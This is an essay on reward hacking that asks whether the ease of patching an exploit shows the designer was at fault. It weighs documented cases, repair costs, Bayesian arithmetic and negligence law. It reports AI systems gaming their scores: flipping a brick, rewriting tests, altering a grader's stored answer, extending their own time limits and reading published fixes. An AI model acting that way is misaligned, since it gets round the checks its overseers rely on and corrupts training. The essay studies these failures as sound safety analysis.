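# What the ease of patching a reward exploit implies about designer fault

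## What is a reward exploit, and what does it take to patch one?

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a video game, a simulated workshop or a folder of computer code, and a program scores what it does. Training then makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Developers have used this method to control robots and to beat the best human players at Go, and they now use it to improve language models at coding and mathematics. The rule that turns the agent's behaviour into a score is called the reward function, and a designer has to write it.

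A reward exploit, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, is behaviour that earns a high score without achieving what the designer intended. Once someone has noticed an exploit, the repair can be very small. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, includes one from a programmer whose Pokémon-playing agent stayed in the first town because the animated flowers and water there kept earning it a reward for novelty. Raising one threshold solved the problem, and the programmer called this "an easy fix". Whether an easy fix means the designer should have got the rule right from the start depends on what a repair involves and which part of the work was easy.

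### How a score stands in for a goal

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, give the learning problem in its standard form. At each time step t the agent observes the state of its surroundings, x_t, and produces an action, u_t, according to its policy, the mapping from observations to actions that training adjusts. It then receives a reward r_t = r(x_t, u_t). Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

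r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The designer's purpose enters this expression only through r. Anything the designer wanted but left out of r has no effect on what the agent learns.

Designers often cannot put the purpose itself into r. Dharna and colleagues give two reasons: success may be so rare that rewarding it alone gives the agent nothing to learn from, or the purpose may be hard to state exactly, as with a suitably polite tone of conversation. So designers write a proxy reward, a reward function that stands in for what they want but can differ from it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) offered the first formal definition of the resulting failure, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance according to the true reward function.

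*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small test case in which both the proxy reward and the true reward can be computed exactly. A language model receives several numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and reaches the target. It works with two files, one containing the problem and its answer, the other containing the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem. Because the model can edit both files, it can rewrite the test so that every answer passes, or change the target to a number it can already reach. An exploit is any attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The researchers used the true reward only to measure how often exploits occurred, not to train the model.

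Khalifa and colleagues point out that a loophole and enough training are sufficient to produce a reward exploit, even if the agent has no hidden agenda. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, likewise trace such behaviour to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. That is why questions of fault tend to focus on the reward's designer.

### The brick that the arm turned over

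Popov and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had six joints and three fingers, and each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. They first tried a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 for everything else. It failed, because random movement almost never produces a stack and the agent therefore had no success to learn from. So they added shaping rewards, which are smaller payments for progress along the way:

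| Stage | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point between the fingertips is in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1.00 |

Beside the grasping condition they noted their assumption: such a height "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

A program has to measure a brick's height at some point on the brick, and in the version that went wrong, this point was on the bottom face. When the brick is upright, a bottom face 3 cm up means that the brick has left the table. The agent learned to flip the brick, which put the bottom face on top, satisfying the condition and earning the grasping bonus without a grasp. Popov and colleagues list this among several "unexpected failure cases" and attribute it to a wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues identify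 the point as the bottom face. Their account can be read as describing a reward that grew with height, but the table in the original paper shows a fixed bonus, so lifting the flipped brick higher would not have increased it.

In simplified form, the rule and one possible repair look like this:

```
As written:
  if height(bottom face) >= 3 cm:  reward 0.25

Repaired:
  if height(bottom face) >= 3 cm
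     and height(top face) > height(bottom face):  reward 0.25
```

The added condition, that the top face be above the bottom face, comes from Krakovna and colleagues. They add that the bottom face of the red brick must line up with the top face of the blue one in the finished stack. They remark that it is easy to miss one of these conditions when specifying the outcome. Measuring the height from a different point, as the original paper's diagnosis suggests, is an alternative of about the same length.

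Flipping the brick probably did not earn the most reward under the rule. The totals that Popov and colleagues report, over 100 for an agent that stacks reliably, imply that the agent received reward at every step. If the faulty version used the amounts in the table, a brick left upside down for the last 130 steps would have earned 32.5 before discounting, and a finished stack over the same period 130. But the agent had to discover these behaviours by trial and error, and it would presumably overturn a brick by accident long before it happened to grasp one, lift it and place it in alignment. A designer who checked only which behaviour earned the most would have found stacking and been reassured. Finding the flaw required checking which other behaviours earned reward.

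### Changing the reward, the environment or the penalties

A patch is a change that a designer makes to stop a known exploit. The extra condition on the brick and the higher novelty threshold in the Pokémon case both change what the designer rewards. Dharna and colleagues distinguish such repairs, which suit a flawed scoring rule, from changes to the training environment, which suit cases where the scoring is reasonable but a bug or missing constraint lets the agent bypass the task. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy, since the rewards and constraints define the task together. A simulator in which bricks could not tip over would also have stopped the flip, but it would have been less realistic.

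Developers who train coding agents often patch exploits by changing the environment. *MiMo-V2.6 (2026)*, a technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes tasks in which an agent must repair a bug in an old version of a public software project. Some agents looked up the published repair instead. Asked to fix a fault in the testing tool pytest, one of them installed a newer release and read the answer in its source code. The developers responded mainly by deleting the later project history, build logs and caches, and by cutting off network access. *Beam Model Technical Report (2026)* also describes cleaning out the project history, as well as grading each submission in a separate environment so that nothing the agent had altered in its workspace could carry over directly into the grading.

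Penalties work differently, because they leave the loophole open and make its use less profitable. In the Beam project a second model examined the submissions that passed the tests, and those it classed as hacks received zero reward. Khalifa and colleagues give a graded version as a formula:

- reward = 1 if the test passes and the solution is correct
- reward = 1 − p if the test passes and the solution is wrong
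- reward = 0 if the test fails

Without any penalty, a model ended up exploiting the test in 96% of cases. Setting the penalty p to 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 brought the rate below 20%, with larger penalties working better, and the model kept improving at the real task. But even at p = 0.75, a detected exploit earns 0.25 while an honest failure earns nothing, so a model that cannot solve the problem still gains by cheating. A penalty also requires a way to detect exploits. In this test case, comparing the files before and after is enough because every exploit involves editing a file, but few tasks allow such a simple check.

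### What "easy to fix" covers

Patching a reward exploit involves finding the flaw, writing a repair, checking that the repair works, and checking that no similar flaws remain. When a designer calls a fix easy, they are usually referring to writing the repair.

Finding the brick flaw took a training run and someone to notice what the arm was doing. The effort needed to find a flaw need not be related to the length of the repair. Some developers now use a separate program for the search. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model in two roles. As a hacker, the model attacks a task's grading program, whose source code it can read. As a fixer, it writes a repair for any flaw the attack finds.

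A repair must block the exploit and still accept honest work. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments (2026)* runs each new test on a known correct solution and on the exploit it is meant to catch. Zeng and colleagues review each repair, replay earlier legitimate solutions against it, and have a model make a fresh attempt at the task. On 102 tasks, they found that one round of unchecked repairs lowered the success rate of Claude Opus 5's non-cheating attempts from 94.4% to 83.0%. With the checks, the rate was 93.8%. A repair to the brick rule could also reject honest work. Requiring a perfectly level top face would stop the flip, but it would also deny the bonus to an arm holding the brick at a slight tilt.

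The search for similar flaws has no such clear end. One task that Zeng and colleagues examined could be beaten independently with fake software packages, fake processes or fake program files. Closing one route left the others open, so the team attacks each repaired version again. Xiaomi's developers did the same with an agent whose only job was to cheat, and it kept finding new weaknesses after each round of repairs. They stopped when the agent could find no more, but continued to audit behaviour during training. The one-line brick repair may also have left a similar flaw. If a long brick stands on its end and leans a little, its top face is slightly higher than its bottom face, and part of the bottom face is well clear of the table. Whether it would earn the bonus depends on the brick's length and on exactly where the program measures the height.

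### From a short fix to a fault

Designer fault here means a failure to take the care that could reasonably be expected of a designer with the knowledge available at the time. The definition is limited to that knowledge because anyone who has watched the arm flip the brick knows something its designers did not know when they wrote the rule.

An exploit can be foreseeable in type or in instance. It is foreseeable in type if a designer could expect some exploit of that general kind, for instance that an agent would find a way to collect a grasping bonus without grasping. It is foreseeable in instance if the designer could expect the particular exploit that occurred, in which this arm turned over this brick because the reward measured height at the brick's bottom face. A designer might well foresee the type but not the instance. Knowing the type can justify a demand for testing or supervision,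 but it is not enough to work out which condition to add.

The inference from an easy patch to a designer's fault can now be set out in steps:

1. The fix was short.
2. So it would have been easy to include at the start.
3. So leaving it out was a fault.

In the brick case, the first step is to observe that one extra condition stops the flip. The second is to treat the size of the finished repair as a measure of the effort that prevention would have required. The third is to apply a standard of conduct, that a careful designer takes precautions that require almost no effort.

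On the rival reading, the hard part was finding the flaw. The repair was short because the agent, by flipping the brick, had already shown which of the many unwritten conditions mattered. Someone who accepts this can grant the first step and still deny that the second follows. The designer might still be at fault, but for failing to search for flaws or to watch for them during training, rather than for leaving out a line whose content was still unknown.

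## How small were the repairs in documented cases?

The argument from an easy patch starts from the claim that the fix was short. The brick rule supports this claim, but one case cannot show what is usual. The fullest record is *AI Finds A Way*, in which Dharna and colleagues collect 26 accounts drawn from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new, first-hand accounts from the scientists involved, and the other ten come from interviews, papers and posts that were already public.

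Twelve of the 26 cases are in the chapter on reward hacking. Five of them record a repair, and five describe a failure but no repair. The other two are a safety test of the language model GPT-4 and an experiment in which the researchers deliberately removed a safeguard, so they hardly needed a repair. Later chapters add three more repairs. Eight repairs are a small sample, but they show how much the work behind a fix can vary.

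### One number, or one list

The Pokémon repair is about as small as a repair can be. Peter Whidden, the programmer, wanted the agent to explore, so the program kept an index of shrunken screenshots and paid a reward whenever the current screen differed enough from everything in the index:

reward if minᵢ d(s, sᵢ) > τ

Here s is the current screen, the sᵢ are the stored ones, d measures how different two screens are, and τ is the threshold. With this rule the agent quickly left the starting room, but outdoors the animated scenery kept pushing the difference above τ. Whidden found the cause by studying the place where the agent had got stuck, and mentions no exploit after raising τ. Dharna and colleagues say the repair was easy because the distraction was obvious, and expect such causes to become harder to identify as tasks grow more complex.

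A repair at a fusion reactor was nearly as small, though far more was at stake. Researchers working with the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network to hold plasma in place by adjusting a reactor's magnetic coils. The first successful agent kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the centre's physicists had thought impossible. It relied partly on coils intended for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists feared something would break and asked the team not to use the strategy again, so the team took those coils out of the agent's control and retrained it.

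In code, that may have meant deleting a few entries from a list, but knowing which ones took people who understood the reactor. The case is also a borderline exploit, because the agent did stabilise the plasma but violated an unwritten requirement that the reactor should survive.

### Changes to the simulated world

OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek among movable walls, boxes and ramps. According to OpenAI, the seekers received −1 if all the hiders were hidden and +1 otherwise, and the hiders received the opposite. In early versions, the playground had no edge, and the hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run, holding it between themselves and the seekers until the game ended. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win this way, but Packt Hub, a technology news site, reported that endless running appeared only "in rare cases".

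The repair added walls around the play area and a penalty for agents that went too far outside it. Both are simple, but the designer has to choose where the walls stand and how large the penalty is. Hiders later learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that forced the ramps through the outer wall, out of the seekers' reach. Seekers later learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. Packt Hub reports that this "box surfing" appeared 380 million episodes into training. Neither source records a patch for it. The hiders responded by locking every box in place before they built their shelter, so competition between the teams served as a repair.

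The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a widely used test of teamwork, produced two exploits. It consists of small battles from the video game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019). The default reward gives points for damage, kills and winning. According to *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lightweight version of the benchmark, the damage reward at each step is the number of health and shield points the team has removed from the enemy, scaled so that the total reward for a battle should be at most 20.

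One enemy faction, the Protoss, has shields that grow back. Killing an enemy with 100 points of health and 50 of shield, for example, takes 150 points of damage. If agents strip the shield and let it recover before stripping it again, they deal another 50 points each time, so three extra rounds double the reward for damage. The agents learned to do this instead of finishing off their opponents.

Dharna and colleagues report that a patch stopped the behaviour, but do not describe it. The patch apparently left regenerated points in the reward, since *SMAClite* warns that the total can still exceed 20 when health and shields recover. *JaxMARL* (2023), a software library that includes a rebuilt version of the battles, went further by replacing the Protoss units' shields with extra health. Its developers reasoned that shields recharge only after ten seconds out of combat, and so would seldom recover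 within one skirmish. That is sensible for ordinary play, but the earlier agents had learned to hold back until the shields returned.

The second StarCraft exploit appeared when the researchers trained agents without the rewards for damage. Rewards rose, and the team took this for progress. When they watched the battles, they saw that the units were leaving the area in which the training program controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI then took control of the units and fought competently. The team changed the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer take control.

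The first flaw was easier to detect from the win rate than the second. The benchmark counts a battle that runs out of time as a defeat, so agents that farmed shields for too long would have had a lower win rate. Agents that handed over to the built-in AI were winning, so the win rate would not have exposed them. Dharna and colleagues describe the boundary exploit as coming after the shield patch. But Jakob Foerster, who supplied the account, places it in "the first experiments" without reward shaping, where stripping shields would have earned nothing. The second exploit may therefore not have resulted from patching the first.

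### Changes to the judge

Some repairs changed the person or system doing the scoring. In one experiment, people watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot claw and chose the clip in which it came closer to grasping an object. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so the claw only appeared to be holding it. OpenAI drew thick white lines in the scene to help the judges estimate depth. This took little work, but it depended on the human review already in place.

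ACES, a system for generating varied programming puzzles, used one language model to write puzzles and a second to label the skills each required. The aim was to fill an archive with every combination of skills. During a test that started from only three puzzles, the developers found that the first model had begun to put comments at the top of simple programs that described them as requiring advanced techniques. The second model copied these descriptions into its labels, and the archive filled with puzzles whose labels varied more than the skills they required. The developers changed the system so that the labelling model saw the code without the comments. Removing comments takes very little code, but the team also had to separate writing a puzzle from describing it, two steps that the system had combined.

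A third team had to replace its scoring method. Rainbow Teaming searches for prompts that cause a language model to give unsafe answers. At first, each prompt's score was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the model's answer was unsafe. The search found strange prompts that confused both the model and the classifier. The classifier then rated safe answers as unsafe, and the archive of saved prompts filled with ones that did not work. The researchers switched to a judge that compares answers with one another, which team member Mikayel Samvelyan calls "more resilient" to this kind of hacking. Whidden made a stronger claim for his repair, that raising a threshold was enough to eliminate the repeated rewards.

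### The boat that was never repaired

One of the best-known reward exploits has no repair on record. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. The developers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, collided with other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

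Jack Clark and Dario Amodei's post reports no change to the score and no second attempt at training. Instead, it discusses research on learning from human demonstrations, asking people to evaluate the agent's behaviour, and training on many similar games so that a system can infer their usual goal. Clark and Amodei think a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling, but they do not describe trying it. A shorter repair could be to reward each target only once per lap, although the program would then have to keep track of the boat's laps. Since the post reports no test of any such change, the boat race is not evidence that reward exploits have short fixes.

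Later accounts changed a detail that matters for judging fault. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind wrote that the agent "was given a shaping reward" for hitting blocks along the track, which sounds as if its trainers had added the reward. In OpenAI's account, the points were part of the game. The developers had reused a scoring rule made for human players, not written a faulty one themselves. If they were at fault, it was for failing to check whether the rule suited its new use.

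### When the submission is a program

Coding agents can attack the scoring program itself. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, looks for mathematical results by evolving short programs. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, recalls that some of these programs returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones, and others returned lists of identical values to trigger an unusual case in the scoring. One found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match.

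Novikov does not say how the team stopped each of these exploits, but the fixes probably took different amounts of work. Checking the output's type takes one line of code, and checking for degenerate lists takes one line for each kind that someone has thought of. Protecting the stored answer requires running the submission where it cannot reach the scoring program's memory, which is an infrastructure change similar to the separate grading environment in the Beam project.

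An early exit, in which a program ends before its tests have run, can be easy or hard to repair. If the grader passes any program that stops without an error, a submission can earn full marks by stopping early. Requiring a result from every test is a short repair, but it fails if the submission runs alongside the grader and can write the results itself.

The AI Scientist, a system that proposes and runs machine-learning experiments, had a two-hour limit on each run. When an experiment took too long, the system edited the code to extend the limit to four hours instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it added a command that made its script restart itself repeatedly until it crashed. Its developers call such attempts "easy to spot and patch" at current levels of ability, but they do not describe a patch. The obvious patch for the time limit is to enforce it from outside the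 files that the system can edit, which may be quick to set up but takes more than changing the limit back to two hours.

### The repairs compared

The accounts give no line counts, so the sizes below are estimates from the descriptions.

| Case | How people noticed | Repair | Size | Repair rounds | Later exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | Programmer studied where the agent was stuck | Higher novelty threshold | One number | 1 | None reported |
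| Fusion reactor | Physicists recognised a harmful use of coils | Fewer coils under the agent's control | One list, then retraining | 1 | None reported |
| Hide-and-seek | Not stated | Outer walls and a penalty for leaving | Two additions | 1 | Ramp removal, box surfing |
| StarCraft shields | Not stated | Not stated | Unknown | 1 | Perhaps the boundary exploit |
| StarCraft boundary | Team watched the battles | New boundary logic | Change to the environment, length unknown | 1 | None reported |
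| Robot claw | Not stated | Depth lines for the judges | Small visual change, with human review | 1 | None reported |
| ACES puzzles | Test with three starting puzzles | Labelling model sees only the code | Small change to the pipeline | 1 | None reported |
| Rainbow Teaming | Archive held ineffective prompts | Judge that compares answers | New scoring method | 1 | None reported |
| Boat race | Not stated | None reported | None | 0 | Not applicable |

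Only the Pokémon repair clearly fits on one line, though the reactor repair probably comes close. The claw, the puzzles and the hide-and-seek arena each needed either a modest change in more than one place or a change to something other than the reward. Rainbow Teaming needed a new scoring method. It is a fairly safe guess that a competent programmer could finish most of these edits within a day or so, and the premise that fixes are short holds in that sense, but not in the sense that the designer merely left out a line that could have been typed in at the start.

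The column of ones should be read with some caution, because an anecdote usually ends when the fix works, and none of these accounts describes a systematic search for further flaws afterwards. "None reported" may mean that no further repair was needed, that nobody looked again, or that the storyteller left out what happened next.

### Which exploits become stories

An exploit enters a collection only if someone notices it, remembers it and thinks it worth telling. Dharna and colleagues publish the call in which they asked for stories of AI surprising its creators, especially in ways that could seem unsafe, and said they looked forward to "exciting, amusing, worrisome, and/or insightful contributions". They also approached researchers who had already told them such a story, for instance over drinks at a conference. Collecting stories this way is good for finding out what can happen, but it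 cannot show how often a repair takes one line.

*Specification gaming examples in AI*, an older list, had a similar filter. Victoria Krakovna, who also co-wrote *AI Finds A Way*, compiled it in 2018 from existing lists and invited readers to submit more. It was for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", so it leaves out cases where designers could reasonably disagree about whether the agent had cheated. Those cases are probably the hardest to repair, because designers must decide what is wrong with a behaviour before they can write a rule against it.

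A calculation with invented numbers shows how much such filters could distort the public record. Suppose that 100 exploits had short fixes and another 100 had long fixes or none. If researchers report one in five of the first group and one in twenty of the second, the record will contain 20 cases with short fixes and 5 without, so short fixes will make up 80% of the reported cases but only half of the exploits. The bias could also run the other way, since a designer who corrects a dull mistake in two minutes has nothing interesting to report. Nobody has measured these rates. Stories about agents finding loopholes do spread easily when they have a neat ending, but even the boat race, which has no ending, was still used as a teaching case in Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025).

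Some exploits go unrecorded for years. Samvelyan and colleagues' paper on the StarCraft benchmark does not mention the shield exploit, which appears in *AI Finds A Way* only because Samvelyan submitted it. Others go unnoticed in widely used environments. In the dungeon game NetHack, one task rewards an agent for standing next to a character called the Oracle, several levels down. An agent that Klissarov and co-workers trained in 2024 succeeded 40% of the time, which looked like a breakthrough, but it had stayed on the first level. It ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, then waited until a nearby monster took on the Oracle's appearance, which triggered the reward. Agents trained with earlier methods in the same environment had not found the flaw, so a survey of known exploits at that time would have listed nothing to repair there.

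Collections of documented cases also omit flaws that designers prevented. Simulated walking robots usually train under a rule that ends the attempt when the torso drops below a certain height. The rule's stated purpose is to save computing time and make learning more stable. When one group removed it to see what other ways of moving might emerge, the agent immediately fell over and learned to slide along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. A single height limit had prevented that behaviour, which would not have appeared in any collection if the researchers had left the limit in place.

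## Does a short repair show that the flaw was foreseeable?

Most of the repairs on record were short, though few came down to a single line. To reach a finding of fault, the argument has to get from the length of the finished repair to the effort that prevention would have taken, and these are different quantities. The cost of preventing an exploit is roughly

### Three hundred unstated conditions

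Suppose a designer wants a robot to stack bricks, and the reward works only if 300 unwritten conditions hold: the bricks are the right way up, the table does not tip, the arm does not throw a brick past the sensor, and so on. Each condition would take one line of code to add. During training, the agent will exploit three of these omissions. The numbers are invented.

After the first exploit, the designer writes a one-line repair in ten minutes. Before training, the designer would have had to consider all 300 conditions, having no way to know in advance which three mattered. At ten minutes per condition, that would take 50 hours. Even if the designer could tell whether the agent would exploit a condition as soon as they considered it, a search in random order would take an average of about 75 conditions to find the first of the three and about 226 to find them all.

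The gap can also be measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the list, so picking one item from N equally likely ones takes log₂ N bits, or about 8.2 bits for 300 conditions. Naming all three conditions in advance would take about 22 bits, since there are 4,455,100 ways to choose three from 300. The essay *Einstein’s Arrogance* applies the same arithmetic to scientific theories, where picking the right one from 100 million candidates with more than 50% confidence takes at least 27 bits of evidence.

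Each of the eight questions has a form such as "is the condition that the agent will exploit in the first half of the list?" Nobody can answer them before training, but anyone who watches the arm turn over the brick learns all eight answers at once.

Adding all 300 lines could do harm, even though they make only a small program, because each line might reject some honest solution. If each has a 1% chance of doing so, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 300 are harmless is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Real error rates can be much higher. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* reports that 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to block exploits also rejected a known correct solution.

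The example also gives the designer a complete list, which no real designer has. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects designs, to wire up an oscillator that would produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. The winning circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its signal was unsteady. The circuit had become a radio receiver that amplified waves from computers in the laboratory, and these waves were stable enough over the 2-millisecond sampling period to earn a good score. Lengthening the sampling period, a change to one number, might have ruled this out. But a designer could list 300 conditions and still not think to require that no nearby computer give off a usable signal.

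### Finding and fixing ordinary bugs

Programmers meet a similar asymmetry between finding and fixing bugs in ordinary software. Hirsch and Hofer (2021), in *What we can learn from how programmers debug their code*, collected 102 reports of recently fixed bugs. Locating the bug took 4.4 hours on average, and fixing it took 2.1. Of the respondents, 68% rated fixing the bug as easy or very easy, but only 39% said the same of locating it.

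The averages exaggerate the usual gap between locating a bug and fixing it, because the median was one hour for each. A few very difficult bugs account for much of the difference between the averages. The seven memory bugs in the survey took an average of 24.8 hours to locate and 1.3 hours to fix. The sample was also narrow, since most answers came after personal messages to former fellow students.

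For a reward designer, though, the survey probably understates the problem, because the programmers were tracing the source of a failure they already knew about, while a designer has no failure to trace before training. The survey also gives little support to the idea that software flaws are usually confined to one line. Only 36% of the respondents who reported how many statements they had changed had changed just one.

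### How much a short fix should change a judgement

A short fix could still be evidence of carelessness without proving it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. If C means that the designer was careless and F means that the fix was short, then

P(C | F) = P(F | C) P(C) / [P(F | C) P(C) + P(F | not C) P(not C)]

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 designers whose rewards had an exploit were careless, and that the fix is short in 90% of the careless cases and 80% of the careful ones. Then 270 careless and 560 careful designers have short fixes. Learning that a designer's fix was short therefore raises the chance that the designer was careless from 30% to 270 out of 830, or about 33%.

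The effect is small because the two rates are close, which is to be expected. Carelessness makes a flaw more likely to survive until training, but it has much less influence on the length of the repair, which depends on how the program happens to measure things. Careless designers' exploits could even be less likely to have short fixes, because a designer who gave the reward little thought may have chosen a scoring method that needs replacing altogether. If only 70% of careless cases had short fixes, a short fix would lower the estimate to about 27%. With the careless rate back at 90%, a short fix would raise the estimate to even odds only if fewer than 39% of the careful designers' exploits had short fixes.

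Other evidence can raise the estimate far more than a short repair does. Suppose investigators learn that a test designers in the field ordinarily ran at the time would have exposed the flaw. If that is true in 80% of careless cases and 10% of careful ones, the estimated probability that the designer was careless rises to about 77%.

| Evidence | Rate if careless | Rate if careful | Chance of carelessness, starting from 30% |
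|---|---|---|---|
| The fix was short | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| A standard test would have exposed the flaw | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| A test that few designers ran would have exposed the flaw | 80% | 60% | 36% |

The last row matters because a test can be simple without being standard. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight simple sanity checks for reward functions, applied them to published work on self-driving cars, and found flaws almost everywhere. When nearly everyone in a field fails a check, failing it is little evidence that a particular designer was more careless than the rest. The whole field may have fallen short of reasonable care, but that would be a criticism of the field's usual practice and would need a separate argument. A check published in 2021 also couldn't count against someone who wrote a reward function in 2016, unless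 the idea behind it was already familiar.

### The case against the designer

The example with 300 conditions favours the designer because it treats every condition as equally likely to matter and equally hard to think of. Real omissions vary in both respects, and some can be found without any search. In the boat race, the targets reappeared after the boat hit them, which anyone could learn by playing the game for a few minutes. Dharna and colleagues make the general point that rewarding an agent for collecting items along a path becomes a trap if the items come back. A designer who gives the reappearing targets even a one-in-four chance of causing trouble needs only two more bits of information to identify the flaw, compared with eight in the example.

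The research literature makes the Pokémon case look worse for the designer. An agent that rewards itself for novelty can get stuck watching something that never stops changing, which researchers call the "noisy TV" problem. Dharna and colleagues describe the animated flowers as a classic instance and trace the name to a 2017 paper, several years before Peter Whidden's account of the Pokémon agent. Knowing about the problem would have given Whidden a reason to leave the character beside moving water and check whether the reward kept coming, though it would not have shown him which threshold to choose.

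The list of likely omissions may also be short. *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (Karampatsis, 2019) collected 153,652 single-statement bug fixes from 1,000 popular Java projects and found that about 33% matched one of 16 templates. If mistakes in reward functions recur in the same way, a designer with a good checklist could catch a large share of them by checking far fewer than 300 possibilities.

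Finally, designers know that exploits happen. Dharna and colleagues resist the temptation to blame whoever wrote the reward, on the grounds that experienced developers expect most reward functions to have loopholes. But that expectation can equally support blaming the designer, since people who expect loopholes ought to look for them. Zeng and colleagues had three leading models try to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, without access to the grading code, and found exploits in 22% of them. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used set of tasks, the share was 53%. A designer who writes a hundred such tasks and assumes they are all sound is ignoring this evidence.

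### Expecting some exploit and expecting this one

The usual answer to this case is that designers could foresee the type of exploit but not the instance. Eliezer Yudkowsky explains how this can happen in *Unforeseen maximum*. A designer considers a set of behaviours D and finds that the highest-scoring one, d, is also the one they want. The agent searches a larger set, which includes an unwanted behaviour a that scores higher than d. Nobody can name a in advance, because a is by definition something the designer did not consider. But the gap between the two sets is predictable, so Yudkowsky calls unforeseen maxima a "foreseeable difficulty". The brick flip fits this only loosely, because it probably earned less than a finished stack, but it too lay outside what the designers had considered.

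In the Java data, bugs that fit the templates occur about once in every 1,600 to 2,500 lines of code, so a programmer who knows all 16 templates still needs about 11 bits of information to pick out the faulty line. Reward functions are usually much shorter than 1,600 lines, so a designer can read every line, but reading may not help when the flaw is a missing condition. For example, the boat's score looks reasonable to someone who doesn't know how the lagoon is laid out.

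Yudkowsky also gives an example of someone foreseeing a specific exploit. In 2009 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise improvements in how well it compressed its sensory data, expecting this to lead to science and art. By his own account, Yudkowsky objected in the question session that the AI would do better to build devices that encrypted very regular data and then revealed the key. The data would look random at first and then compress almost to nothing. He found this flaw without a training run. Yudkowsky suggests that people miss such options because they search for behaviour that is normal and that they like. A designer may therefore miss flaws in their own reward that a colleague whose only job is to look for exploits may find quickly.

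This weakens the designer's defence. Being unable to predict the particular loophole excuses the designer for leaving out the line, but not for failing to ask a colleague, run a test or watch the first hours of training, because none of those precautions requires predicting what will go wrong. Dharna and colleagues expect loopholes and likewise conclude that designers should test new objectives rigorously and repeatedly, and continue to distrust them afterwards.

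### The duty to test

Courts have drawn a similar line between knowing a danger and predicting an accident. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a House of Lords case, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, surrounded by lit paraffin lamps, while they took a tea break. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, burning him severely. Experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, and the Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim for that reason. The Lords allowed his appeal because it was foreseeable that a child playing with a lamp might get burned, and it did not matter that the burns came about in an unforeseeable way. Lord Morris thought the workmen should have left someone behind to keep children away, which would have worked even if nobody knew how paraffin behaves in a manhole.

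Clarence Borel, an American insulation worker, developed asbestosis and a form of lung cancer. Medical journals had discussed asbestosis since the 1920s, but none of the manufacturers had tested how their products affected the people who installed them. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and gave them a duty to test, with research "commensurate with the dangers involved".

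Neither case concerned software, and both involved serious physical injury. Under *Borel*, the duty to test grows with the danger. The programmer of an agent that stares at animated flowers therefore owes very little testing, since the agent hurts nobody, while the team that trained an agent to control the magnetic coils of a fusion reactor owed much more.

Philosophers disagree about how specific a person's foresight must be before blame is fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses the case of John, who presses a button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks her arm. Some philosophers hold that John is to blame for the broken arm only if he believed Mary might break an arm. Others think it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt. On the stricter view, a designer who never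 imagined an upside-down brick is not directly to blame for the flip. It would be enough on the looser view if the designer had believed that the robot arm might collect the grasping bonus without grasping.

Even on the stricter view, John may be to blame for his ignorance. If he took the button for a light switch because he had thrown away the instructions unread, he was at fault for throwing them away. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves a person unaware that what they do later is wrong. For a reward designer, the equivalent might be launching a long training run without first watching a short one. Some philosophers would excuse a designer who did not realise at the time what skipping the short run risked. Designer fault, as defined here, does not require that awareness, because a designer can fall short of reasonable care without noticing.

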